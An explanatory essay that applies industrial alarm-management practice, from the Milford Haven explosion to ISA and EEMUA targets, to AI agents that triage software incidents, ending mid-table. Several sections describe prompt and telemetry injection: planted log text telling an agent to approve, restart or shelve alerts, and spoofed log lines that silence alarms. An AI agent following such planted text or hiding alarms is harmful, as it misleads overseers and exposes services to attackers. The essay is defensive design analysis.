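# What industrial alarm management teaches about agents acting on monitoring data

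## Alarms and actuators in a plant, logs and agents in software

Alarm management is the branch of process engineering that covers which abnormal conditions should trigger an alarm telling a plant operator to act, how many alarms an operator can handle, and what the operator should do when one sounds. It developed in refineries, chemical works and power stations alongside process safety, whose engineers build automatic systems that shut valves and stop pumps when a reading passes a limit. In both fields, a person or an automatic system has to change a running plant based on measurements that are sometimes wrong.

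Software companies now have this difficulty too. Their staff watch live services through logs and error reports, and have begun to hand part of that work to AI agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, put its DevOps Agent on general release on 31 March 2026. According to its current documentation, the agent starts investigating as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives, then proposes steps to repair the fault, check the repair and reverse it if necessary (AWS, 2026). *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from the software company Cognition handles thousands of alerts a day, and that it dealt with half of the incidents at one customer, AngelList, on its own.

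Over decades, plant engineers have developed rules for when to trust a reading enough to act on it. Some of these rules fit an agent well, but others assume something about the source of readings that is often false in software.

### A tank that fills too high

A storage tank receives petrol from a pipeline. A gauge measures the level, and an operator or a controller closes the inlet valve when the petrol reaches the normal fill level. The gauge, controller, operator and valve form the ordinary control loop. The valve is its actuator, the part that changes the plant. If the valve jams half open, petrol keeps flowing in.

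The British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, sets out levels above the normal one. The first is a high alarm, which uses the same gauge. According to the summary of the standards in exida's *Alarm Management*, an alarm in the strict sense alerts an operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what has gone wrong and stop the flow some other way, perhaps by walking out to a hand valve.

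Designers place the alarm by working backwards from the time an operator needs to respond. If the level rises 2 centimetres a minute and the slowest credible response takes 15 minutes, the alarm has to sound at least 30 centimetres below the next level up. A walk-through with operators gives the minimum response time. Designers then add an allowance for uncertainty and hesitation, since an operator may fear criticism for stopping a transfer. The whole response has to fit inside the process safety time, which is the interval between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts.

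If the operator fails, the petrol reaches a "high-high" device with its own sensor. On some tanks this device only sounds a second alarm, but on better-protected ones it triggers a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state without human action. Chemical Processing's *Don't Underestimate Overfilling's Risks* describes the simplest kind, a hard-wired circuit that connects an independent level sensor to an independent valve or motor cut-off.

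Purely physical protection comes last. On a pressure vessel, a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. A petrol tank stands inside a bund, a wall that holds spilt liquid. The bund can keep petrol out of soil and rivers, but it can't stop a vapour cloud from forming and exploding.

Engineers call each of these defences a layer of protection. *What are Your Safety Layers and How Do They Compare* (2014), an American Institute of Chemical Engineers article on the Bhopal disaster, lists the usual order: the design of the process, basic controls with their alarms, critical alarms with manual intervention, automatic shutdown, relief devices, containment dikes and the plant's emergency response. Under the British guidance, a layer counts only if it works by itself, shares nothing important with the other layers or with the original fault, and can be tested. An alarm qualifies only in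 combination with an operator who knows what to do and a valve that stops the flow.

The insistence on independence comes from the arithmetic. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplication:

accident frequency = frequency of the starting fault × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

They then add up the results for all the starting faults, with further factors for circumstances such as how often anyone fills the tank. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* limits what designers may claim. For an ordinary control system, one not built to the safety standard, they must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years of continuous running. For an alarm that reaches the operator through that control system, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction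 in risk. If the automatic shutdown also reduces the risk tenfold, the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years, provided the operator has a different valve to close.

If the starting fault is a stuck gauge instead of a jammed valve, the high alarm does not sound, because it depends on that gauge, and it cannot be credited as protection. The estimate falls to about once in 110 years, even though the equipment on the tank is the same.

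### A web service that runs out of memory

A web service records data about itself, called telemetry. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) sorts telemetry into logs, which are text records of single events such as an error; metrics, which are numbers tracked over time, such as processor load; and traces, which follow one request through the programs that help to answer it. Monitoring software stores this data and compares it with alert rules. A rule might fire, for example, when too many requests for missing pages arrive within a few minutes. The alert then goes to the on-call engineer or to an agent.

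An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task. The model only produces text, so a program runs the tools. The program gives the model the task, the alert and a list of tools, such as a log search or a command that restarts a server. The model names a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text. This repeats until the output is a diagnosis, a repair or a request for human help. Older monitoring software follows the same path for every incident. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), agents differ because they choose each step based on what they have found so far. For example, an agent that finds a slow service can query its traces, inspect the latest release, or stop and escalate.

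Microsoft gives an example in the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.) At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a live service. The agent queries the telemetry and finds that memory use has risen over two hours to 94 per cent. It checks for recent releases, finds none, and retrieves a record of an earlier incident in which a restart helped. It posts this evidence and proposes restarting the service. An engineer presses "Approve", and the agent runs the command, measures again and finds memory use down to 42 per cent.

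Those few minutes involve several distinct jobs. The first is triage, which *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reduces to whether the alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. Diagnosis explains the mechanism of the fault, and remediation repairs it. An agent can do one of these well and another badly. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release keeps too much data in memory. The service slows down, customers' checkouts retry their payments, and the extra traffic slows it further. A restart helps for a while, but the fault remains until someone withdraws the release.

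Microsoft's agent found no recent release that could explain the problem, and chose a restart because one had worked before. The drop to 42 per cent confirms only that the symptom went away. If the cause was a slow memory leak, the restart would have produced the same drop, and another alert would have followed a few nights later.

Agents' ability to find causes is still changing. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates the company's model as superhuman at going through logs and traces but still prone to mistaking correlation for cause. By October 2026, Rachleff and colleagues had an agent that scored 100 per cent on SREGym, a benchmark in which agents must identify the root cause of faults planted in running systems and produce a working repair. They concede that until the past year agents announced answers too quickly.

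Authority is the set of actions that a person, controller or agent can carry out, including their size and rate. It is separate from skill. Microsoft's agent starts with read access only. Once an administrator grants more, it can run any command in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands that involve the store of passwords and keys. In review mode, a human approves each change to the infrastructure, while in autonomous mode the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents on live services, but new incident response plans default to autonomous mode.

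Zhao and colleagues graded 22 systems by the level of authority their developers had tested. Fourteen only advised a human, six could query telemetry but change nothing, and two could make changes within tight limits. Those figures describe the research literature up to August 2026. Commercial practice appears to have moved faster, judging by AngelList's half of all incidents.

### Where the two chains match

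| Job | Storage tank | Web service |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sensor: a level gauge | Log, metric or trace |
| Call for attention | Alarm | Alert |
| Decide | Operator | On-call engineer or agent |
| Change the system | Valve or pump | Command that restarts, resizes or reverts |

The third row leaves out a difference between automatic shutdowns and agents. An automatic shutdown also decides, but its fixed logic ties one reading and one limit to one action. An agent in autonomous mode acts with as little human involvement but has far more possible actions, so it resembles an operator and a trip system combined. Human approval in review mode is also a weaker layer of protection than it looks, because the engineer woken at 3:47 sees the agent's summary of the telemetry. Unless the engineer checks something else, the approval depends on the same information as the proposal, much as the high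 alarm depends on the same gauge as the control loop.

A level gauge returns a number somewhere between empty and full, which can be wrong only by being too high, too low or stuck. A software metric such as memory use is nearly as narrow, but a log line may contain text written by anyone who can send the service a request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) gives two ordinary examples from cloud storage: the name of a requested file, and the "user agent" string with which a browser or other program identifies itself. The sender chooses both, and the cloud provider records them word for word, as it should, so a stranger with no password can put a sentence into a company's records.

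Attackers have long forged log entries to hide their tracks or confuse investigators. When a language model reads the logs, attackers can also use a newer method called prompt injection, which means planting text in the data to make the model follow their instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text in one stream and predicts what comes next from all of it.

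The article's title refers to an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by passing the visitor's text to the database in a way that guarantees it will never run as a command. Language models have no such boundary between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training a model to give less weight to instructions inside data, or by marking the data as data, but neither measure rules one out.

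An attacker can plant text in logs to mislead an agent that reads them, for example into issuing a restart command. Security researchers call this telemetry injection. Until Pasquini and colleagues tried it on working agents, research on AI for IT operations had generally treated telemetry as trustworthy.

### Three origins of a wrong reading

Some wrong readings come from random faults, such as a stuck float, a corroded wire or a server dropping part of its log. A second device of the same kind will probably not fail in the same hour, so using several devices works well against these faults. Suppose each of three gauges has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a high level, independently of the others, and the shutdown acts when any two detect it. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. The chance that at least two gauges miss the level is about 3 in 10,000.

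A design error is present from the first day and in every copy of the design. AIChE's *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023) describes a company that discovered such an error when its review team asked where the high-high alarms on its solvent tanks were set. An engineer admitted that they were set at 99 per cent of the tank's height, too high to leave anyone time to stop the flow. Maintenance staff checked several tanks and found the same setting on each. The tanks had never overflowed because the person who ordered the solvent bought only enough to fill them to 85 per cent, a habit that no procedure mentioned. Three alarms with this setting on one tank would all have sounded too late. That would be a common cause failure, in which one event or mistake disables several supposedly independent devices.

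The remaining origin of a wrong reading is deliberate deception, in which someone chooses its content and timing. An intruder who reaches a plant's control system can falsify a level, but someone attacking a web service may not need to break in at all. One request can add an entry to a log, a matching record to a trace and an extra count to a metric, so three sources agree because one stranger produced all three. The multiplication in layer of protection analysis also becomes unreliable, because the probability that a layer fails by accident is a poor guide to how often it fails when someone is trying to make it fail. Plant engineers developed independence, voting, testing and limits on authority mainly against random faults and design errors, so these rules may not all protect a system when an attacker can write what the agent reads.

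## The Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994 and the alarm standards

Faulty equipment and some poor engineering decisions caused the explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in west Wales, on Sunday 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. It found, among other things, that the alarm system had overwhelmed the operators when they most needed help.

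### A closed valve that the display showed as open

A thunderstorm crossed the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 that morning. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its database of industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards, records a 0.4-second power loss followed by a series of dips. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly. Safety valves opened on the column that separates crude oil, and lightning ignited the escaping vapour. Staff shut down the crude unit, and by the end of the morning only the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products for fuels, was still running.

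The cracking unit had briefly lost its feed and regained it just before 8:00, so the liquid levels in its vessels were swinging. Liquid kept flowing into the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. The column's outlet valve had stuck shut, but the control system showed it open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, which burns waste gas.

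Material bound for the flare first passed through a knockout drum, a vessel that catches liquid so that only gas reaches the flare. The drum originally had automatic pumps that emptied it quickly into waste tanks. Years before the explosion, the refinery replaced this arrangement with a slow recycling system to lose less product. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) lists that modification among the root causes, and HSE found that nobody had assessed its possible consequences.

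Around midday the operators were trying to restart a gas compressor whose shutdown had sent a large load of vapour to the flare system. The drum overfilled. Liquid entered an outlet pipe that was designed for gas and thinned by corrosion, and the pipe broke at a bend. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. Thirty seconds later, at 13:23, a heater 110 metres away ignited the cloud. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, largely because few staff were on site on a Sunday. The fires burned until Tuesday evening, and the refinery needed 18 weeks to return to full capacity.

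HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Two operators dividing them equally would have had less than five seconds for each, which is enough time to press the button that acknowledges an alarm but not to work out what caused it.

The alarm flood is the best-known fact about the accident, but liquid had been collecting behind the closed valve for hours before it began. Even with fewer alarms, operators might have missed the build-up, because no screen gave an overview of the process. A mass balance would have exposed the problem. If 100 tonnes an hour enter a column and 40 leave, the column gains 60, whatever the valve indicator shows. The Joint Research Centre's list of lessons from HSE's investigation says that screens should include such balances and that companies should train staff to work them out when a level behaves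 oddly.

A separate controller could automatically shut down three areas the company had identified as critical to safety: the reaction system, the gas compressor and the power recovery machinery. The debutaniser was not one of them, so its protection depended on people noticing a problem.

### The standards in force

Three documents now set the usual practice. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Its fourth and current edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has a new structure, terms aligned with the formal standards, and new material on remote sites, according to a trade magazine article, Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is the American standard, from the International Society of Automation, and its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for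 the Process Industries* (2016). IEC 62682 is the international standard, which the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted from the American one. Its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), makes mostly small changes to follow ISA's 2016 revision.

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists the British version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, and EEMUA 191 as a related document.

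All three came after Milford Haven, and much of their content addresses the problems in that control room: too many alarms, no useful priorities, and no agreed response to each alarm. They do less about the valve indicator. *De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a guide from the control-system maker Honeywell, points out that the ISA lifecycle leaves out sensors and the valves they report on. Even with perfect compliance, the operators would have had fewer alarms but the same false reading of the valve.

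### What counts as an alarm

ISA and IEC define an alarm the same way, and the safety consultancy exida explains the definition clause by clause. An alarm is a sound or a visible signal, so a limit that only triggers a log entry or moves a valve is not an alarm. It is directed at the operator, so information for engineers, technicians or managers does not count. It indicates a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition. It also requires a timely response, so a signal the operator can safely leave until tomorrow should not be an alarm.

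In Honeywell's example, a pump failing to start when it should counts as an alarm, provided the operator can still do something about it, but a pump starting as expected does not.

EEMUA has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, which are messages that fail one or more of these tests. The word "alert" can confuse people who move between industrial plants and software. In a plant it means something less than an alarm, while in software it covers everything from a failing database to a successful backup, often sent through the same channel.

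### How an alarm earns its place

ISA describes alarm management as a lifecycle of ten stages, lettered A to J. The plant first writes a philosophy document that sets out its definitions, priorities, targets and responsibilities. Staff then identify possible alarms, often from hazard studies or past incidents, and rationalise them. They move on to detailed design and then implementation, which includes testing and training. Once the alarm is in operation, technicians maintain it and staff monitor the whole system's performance. Any change needs formal approval, which sends it back to the earlier stages. The plant is also audited periodically to check that it still follows its own philosophy.

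Most proposed alarms should fail at rationalisation. In ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), this process starts with justification, when the team checks whether the proposed alarm meets the criteria in the alarm philosophy. If it does, the team records the type of alarm, its limit, the likely cause, the consequence and the operator's action, then assigns a priority and a class.

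An alarm team works from the worst consequence the operator can prevent, while designers of an automatic shutdown work from the worst that could happen. Nick Sands of the chemical company DuPont, who co-chaired the ISA committee, draws this distinction in the Control Global interview *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*. After a successful shutdown there may be nothing left for the operator to prevent, in which case a message is enough. If the shutdown fails, for example because a valve did not close, the alarm deserves the plant's highest priority.

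The alarm limit must also leave the operator enough time to respond, as with the high alarm on the petrol tank. But if the limit is too close to normal operating values, ordinary fluctuations will set off the alarm. Some proposed alarms can't meet both conditions, and those hazards need automatic protection instead.

Operators use priority to decide which alarm to deal with first. The team sets it using a grid of the time available, from under three minutes to over thirty, and the severity, from minor to catastrophic. Class is an administrative label for things like testing and training, and the operator rarely needs to know it.

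Solvay engineers Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers describe this work at the company's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. In the control room, old alarms filled three or four pages of the screen, and most alarms had the top priority by default. Someone had turned off the alarm horn when the plant opened, and it had stayed off. Over six months, a team of operators and engineers reviewed about 9,000 alarms. The alarm load fell by 84 per cent, and the horn was turned back on.

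The team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, which makes roughly 66 hours in total, or about 26 seconds per alarm. That is too short to discuss cause, consequence, action and timing, so the team presumably handled similar alarms in batches or did much of the work between meetings. Even afterwards, 10 to 12 alarms were active at any one time, slightly above the limit of 10 standing alarms that EEMUA's 2013 edition suggested for a large system. Still, the 84 per cent cut suggests that most of the old alarm load had never needed an operator.

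### How many alarms, and how urgent

Honeywell summarises the targets in ISA's current edition, which apply to each operator's position:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1, and at most about 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | Under 1% |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% |
| Share of all alarms from the 10 most frequent | 1% to 5% at most |
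| Alarms active for 24 hours or more | Fewer than 5 on any day |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

A plant may add a fourth, "highest" priority for fewer than 1 per cent of alarms. Reporting software usually counts a flood as starting at 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ending when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes.

An average of one alarm every 10 minutes comes to 144 a day, about seven of them high priority. The average alone would be a poor safeguard, because it allows 52,560 alarms a year, and a burst like the one at Milford Haven would raise that total by only half a per cent. That is why there are separate limits on peaks and floods. EEMUA's 2013 edition also graded the number of alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset. Under 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will very likely make operators abandon the alarm system. The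 rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 257 alarms in 10 minutes.

These numbers depend on how quickly a person can detect a problem, diagnose it and respond, and they leave time for the operator's other work. A low alarm rate proves little about quality, since a plant can reach it by setting limits too loosely or by hiding alarms. Scofield and colleagues argue for getting each alarm right first and letting the rate result from that. That order seems better, particularly because HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* treats a defined response, and enough time to carry it out, as requirements for every alarm.

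The shares for each priority work in a similar way. Sands says that when a team has prioritised properly, "a high-priority alarm is a scary thing". If most alarms are labelled critical, the label no longer helps operators choose which to deal with first. Constant false alarms also reduce operators' trust in the system.

### Deadbands, delays and hidden alarms

Some nuisance alarms have a well-chosen limit but a noisy signal. Suppose a tank alarm sounds at 90 per cent full and the liquid ripples around that level. The alarm will start and stop several times a minute, which engineers call chattering. A deadband stops this by making the alarm clear at a lower level than the one that starts it. With a deadband of 2 per cent, the alarm sounds at 90 per cent and clears only when the level drops to 88.

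An on-delay stops brief spikes from setting off an alarm. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a specification for exchanging industrial data, gives the example of an electric motor. A motor normally draws a heavy current for a moment when it starts, but a heavy current that lasts is a fault. With an on-delay, the alarm sounds only if the current stays above the limit for the whole delay. An off-delay keeps an alarm active for a set time after the reading returns to normal.

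An alarm delay leaves less time to respond. On a tank that rises 2 centimetres a minute, a one-minute delay reduces the margin by 2 centimetres. ISA (2024), a technical report on basic alarm design, therefore treats alarm type, delay and deadband as choices to make for each alarm.

Alford (2019), in *Applying Alarm Management*, describes alarms with a limit, a deadband and delays as basic. More advanced alarms add logic, often to hide an alarm when it would mean nothing, which is called suppression by design. At the Solvay plant, for instance, low pressure downstream of a pump used to raise an alarm every time someone switched the pump off. Engineers stopped these nuisance alarms by making the alarm depend on whether the pump was running.

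If the pump stops because it has failed, that rule hides the low-pressure alarm just when the operator needs it. The plant must therefore have another alarm for a pump that has stopped when it should be running. Suppression also relies on the system's own record of its state, which can be wrong. At Milford Haven, a rule that hid a "no flow" alarm whenever the valve appeared to be open would have relied on the one indicator that was wrong.

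Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Sands found that most of the people in one of his courses had shelved alarms, but only a few had received any training in shelving. An operator may shelve an alarm for a whole eight-hour shift so that it never appears in that shift's summary. IEC has separate provisions for shelving the most important alarms, for keeping records, and for reviewing alarms at shift change. EEMUA's 2013 edition suggested a limit of 30 shelved alarms on a large system, not counting those under maintenance. ISA's target for alarms hidden outside the approved methods is zero.

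Instruments that need repair have their own category, out of service, which requires a clear repair date so that they aren't left broken indefinitely.

### Five alerts from an online shop

Consider an invented online shop with four web servers, one database and an on-call engineer. Its monitoring software sends five kinds of alert, all at the same priority. A rationalisation team would fill in something like this:

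| Alert | Likely cause | Consequence if nobody acts | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor load above 80% for a minute | Busy period | None while pages load normally | None, as the system adds a server by itself | Rejected |
| Nightly backup finished | Scheduled job | None | None | Rejected |
| Database disk 90% full | Growing records, or a program writing too much | Orders fail when the disk is full | Enlarge the disk, 30 minutes | Kept with a new limit, medium |
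| More than 5% of checkouts fail | Faulty release, or trouble at the payment company | Lost sales every minute | Withdraw the release, or switch payment company | Kept with a delay, high |
| A web server has stopped responding | Crash or hardware fault | Slow pages at the evening peak | Replace the server, 10 minutes | Kept with suppression, low |

High processor load helps to explain other faults, so the measurement is worth keeping for someone investigating slow pages, but that doesn't justify having the processor alert wake anybody.

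Like the alert for the pump that started on time, the backup alert fails the review because it reports something normal. An alert for a missing backup would pass, because a missing backup is abnormal, it has a consequence, and someone can run the job again. People are bad at noticing when a routine message fails to arrive, so the team should propose a new alarm for "no good backup by 6 a.m." and put it through the same review.

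The problem with the disk alarm is that its limit is a fixed percentage. Suppose the disk holds 1,000 gigabytes and orders add 2 gigabytes an hour. An alarm at 90 per cent full is too early, because 50 hours remain and the engineer could have slept. If a faulty program writes 200 gigabytes an hour, the same alarm is too late, because only 30 minutes remain and the repair takes that long. An alarm that sounds when the disk is on course to fill within four hours would work in both cases.

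The team keeps the checkout alert almost unchanged, since it measures what the shop cares about and catches failures whose causes nobody anticipated. They add a two-minute delay because a few customers with expired cards can briefly push the rate over 5 per cent.

The server alert is the hardest of the five. Every new release restarts the four servers in turn, so the team gets four alerts although nothing is wrong. The team decides to hide a server's alert while the release tool is restarting that server, for five minutes at most and for one server at a time. If the server is still down after five minutes, or a second one stops, the team gets an alert.

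Three of the five remain, all with changes. The shop's engineer will get fewer messages, and each one now includes an action to take.

### When an agent reads the alarms

Most of that review assumed a tired human operator. An agent can easily handle as many alarms as Milford Haven produced, so the main reason for the rate limit no longer applies. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each alarm message took 50 tokens, all 275 would come to 13,750, which a current model can take in at once. Cognition's on-call agent already handles thousands of alerts a day, while ISA's target for a human operator is 144.

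Agents have other limits, including context length, the amount of text a model can work with at one time. It matters little for alarms but a great deal for raw logs. A service that writes 2,000 lines a minute at 50 tokens a line produces 6 million tokens an hour. Nobody would want to feed all of that to a model for every incident, so something has to select what the agent reads. Alarms are one way to do this, because a good alarm directs the agent to the right ten minutes of the right log.

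Investigations also cost money. At each step, the model processes all the accumulated text again. With 100,000 tokens of logs and 20 steps, that is 2 million tokens for one investigation. AI companies charge for repeated text, though usually at a lower rate. Some agents begin investigating as soon as an alert arrives, so each false alert they receive costs money, and an outsider who can set off alerts can run up the bill.

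Distraction is the least certain of these limits. Researchers have begun to measure how noise affects agents, including Amazon's Kiro triage agent. There is reason to expect trouble, because most alarms in a major upset are true but result from one fault, and a model that matches patterns well can build a convincing explanation around any of them. According to the Control Global interview, many old control panels partly solved this problem by marking which alarm in a sequence had come first, so the operator knew where the trouble began. Software can supply the same information if its servers' clocks agree.

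A fixed number of alerts per 10 minutes is therefore the wrong limit for an agent. The share of alerts that are related to the fault is probably a better measure. A company could test this by replaying past incidents to the agent with increasing numbers of unrelated alerts and noting when its diagnoses get worse. The result will change with each new model, so the company would need to repeat the test.

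The limit on how many alarms a person can handle still matters when an agent needs approval for each repair. Each request goes to a person, reports something abnormal and needs a timely response, so it is an alarm by ISA's definition. If an agent works through an alarm flood and proposes 30 repairs in 10 minutes, the engineer has 20 seconds for each. A flood of requests may do more damage than the original flood, because pressing "Approve" is so easy. The target of one or two alarms in 10 minutes applies to these requests for the same reason it applies to other alarms.

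### Whether the paperwork is still needed

Rationalisation also records in writing the cause, consequence, action and time limit for every alarm. An agent that can search the logs and read the source code might seem able to work these out itself.

That is partly true of causes, but a written list of them can also mislead. The agent in Microsoft's example found a record of an earlier restart that had helped, and proposed another. An operator at Milford Haven with a list of causes for a high level would have reached "outlet valve shut", seen that the display showed the valve open, and moved on. A list is safer if each cause comes with a check that doesn't rely on the suspect reading. The mass balance was such a check, and software has an equivalent. The number of requests a service has received should equal the number it has answered, rejected or dropped, plus those still waiting. If the numbers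 don't add up, some part of the telemetry is wrong, even if the status page shows no fault. The check depends on accurate counters, which should come from different machines.

People have to write down the consequences of a failure, because telemetry doesn't include them. Telemetry can show that checkouts are failing, but not that the shop makes a third of its yearly sales in one week of November, or that a particular customer has a contract with penalties. At the Solvay plant, the review became a way to record what senior operators knew, and junior operators learned from it. An agent starts every incident in the position of a junior operator, unless someone has given it a record like this.

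The written action is the most useful part for safety because the team that rationalised the alarm has already decided which of the agent's possible actions make sense. If the written action for a disk alarm is to provide a larger disk and the agent proposes deleting old files, an engineer or a simple program can spot the mismatch without understanding the diagnosis. The record also predates the incident, so someone who plants a sentence in today's log cannot alter it through the agent, provided the agent has read-only access to it.

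An agent could draft the entries for 9,000 alarms in far less than six months, and people could review the most important ones. But the Solvay engineers credit much of their success to the operators who took part. If people don't debate the entries, they may not learn how the plant works, even if the finished document is the same.

### When an attacker can hide an alarm

Plants write their alarm suppression rules on the assumption that nobody wants the alarm to stay silent. In the pump example, the signal that shows whether the pump is running comes from equipment on the site, but the equivalent signal in software may come from a log that strangers can write to.

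Suppose that, under the shop's rule for restarts, the release tool announces each restart by writing a line to the shared log, and the monitoring software silences that server's alarm when it finds the line. An attacker who learns the wording can send a web request that contains it, for instance in the field that identifies the browser. The service logs the request, the monitoring software finds the text, and the alarm stays silent while the attacker disables the server. It is safer for the monitoring software to get the restart state directly from the release tool, over a connection that requires a password or key. Someone with a stolen staff account could still start a real release, but the rule's other two conditions would limit the silence to five minutes and to one server at a time.

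An attacker can also get staff to silence the alert that would reveal the attack. Many companies have an alert for a burst of requests for missing pages, because intruders often look for weak points that way. If an attacker causes such a burst every night for a week and does nothing else, a tired engineer will probably shelve the alert for the shift. The next burst can then be a real search for a way in. Under the usual targets, staff should tune or remove a frequent alarm as a nuisance. But if outsiders can cause the alarm, the team should first find out who is causing it and why.

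An attacker can also exploit an alarm's delay. The shop's checkout alarm goes off only after two minutes of continuous failures. If an attacker repeatedly blocks checkouts for 110 seconds and then lets them through for 10, the timer never finishes, even though customers can't pay 92 per cent of the time. Random faults almost never follow that pattern, which is why a simple timer works well in a plant. A second rule that adds up all failures over an hour would catch this attack.

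Agents add another route, because a company may let them manage alerts. This is tempting because most alerts are noise and sorting them is dull. But shelving an alarm changes what everyone else can see, so it should be treated as a form of authority, like restarts and deletions. Someone could plant text in a log calling an alert a known false alarm, and an agent that believes it may shelve the alert for the whole team. An agent could also cause a fault with a bad repair and then mistakenly classify the resulting alarm as a harmless side effect of maintenance.

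Some of the plant rules fit this case. An agent can propose shelving an alarm and leave the decision to a person, with a time limit on the shelving that the agent can't extend. The agent should have no say over the most important alarms or any alarm about its own repairs. The monitoring software should keep recording the condition behind a hidden alarm, where neither the agent nor a stranger's web request can alter the record.

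## Experiments on how far people trust alarms and automation

The alarm standards limit how many alarms reach an operator. Psychologists have studied how people respond once they learn that some of those alarms are false. In a typical experiment, students work on a demanding task while an imperfect warning system interrupts them. The results are relevant to engineers who must decide whether to believe an alert and whether to approve an agent's proposed repair.

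### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal periods, where a period might be a minute or an hour. If one period in 1,000 contains a fault, then 1,000 periods produce on average:

true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 999 × 0.05 = 49.95

share of alarms that are true = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 49.95) = 0.019, or about 2 per cent

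Only one alarm in 54 is real, even though the detector works as its maker promised. Normal periods outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on normal periods produces far more false alarms than real ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that false alarms often outnumber real ones even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds.

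Catching more faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, because even a detector that never missed a fault would be right in only 2 per cent of its alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent of normal periods to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent. Requiring two detectors with the original error rates to agree would raise it to 27 per cent if their errors are independent, but the pair would miss about 10 per cent of faults.

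About 949 of the 1,000 periods pass without an alarm, and only one silent period in 19,000 contains a fault. An operator therefore needs to trust the detector very little when it sounds but a great deal when it is silent.

An alarm that is right only 2 per cent of the time can still be worth answering. If each check takes five minutes and a missed fault causes ten hours of repair work, the operator spends four and a half hours on 54 checks to save ten hours of repairs. Someone who ignored every alarm would miss every fault, despite being right 98 per cent of the time.

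### What people do with an unreliable alarm

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms that used sounds from airliner cockpits. The alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered all of them or none.

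Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true and a student answers a random 75 per cent of them, the student is right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Answering every alarm would be right 75 per cent of the time. The detector above is far less reliable than anything in the experiment. A person who matched its rate of true alarms would answer one alarm in 54 and so ignore nearly all the real faults.

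Researchers distinguish two forms of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing and getting on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed faults should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two are separate in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

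In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. There were 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and half of them included a failure. One group had no aid. The others had a synthesised voice that announced failures, and the researchers told each of these groups whether its aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

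| Group | The aid's record | Average time to report a failure | Average time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
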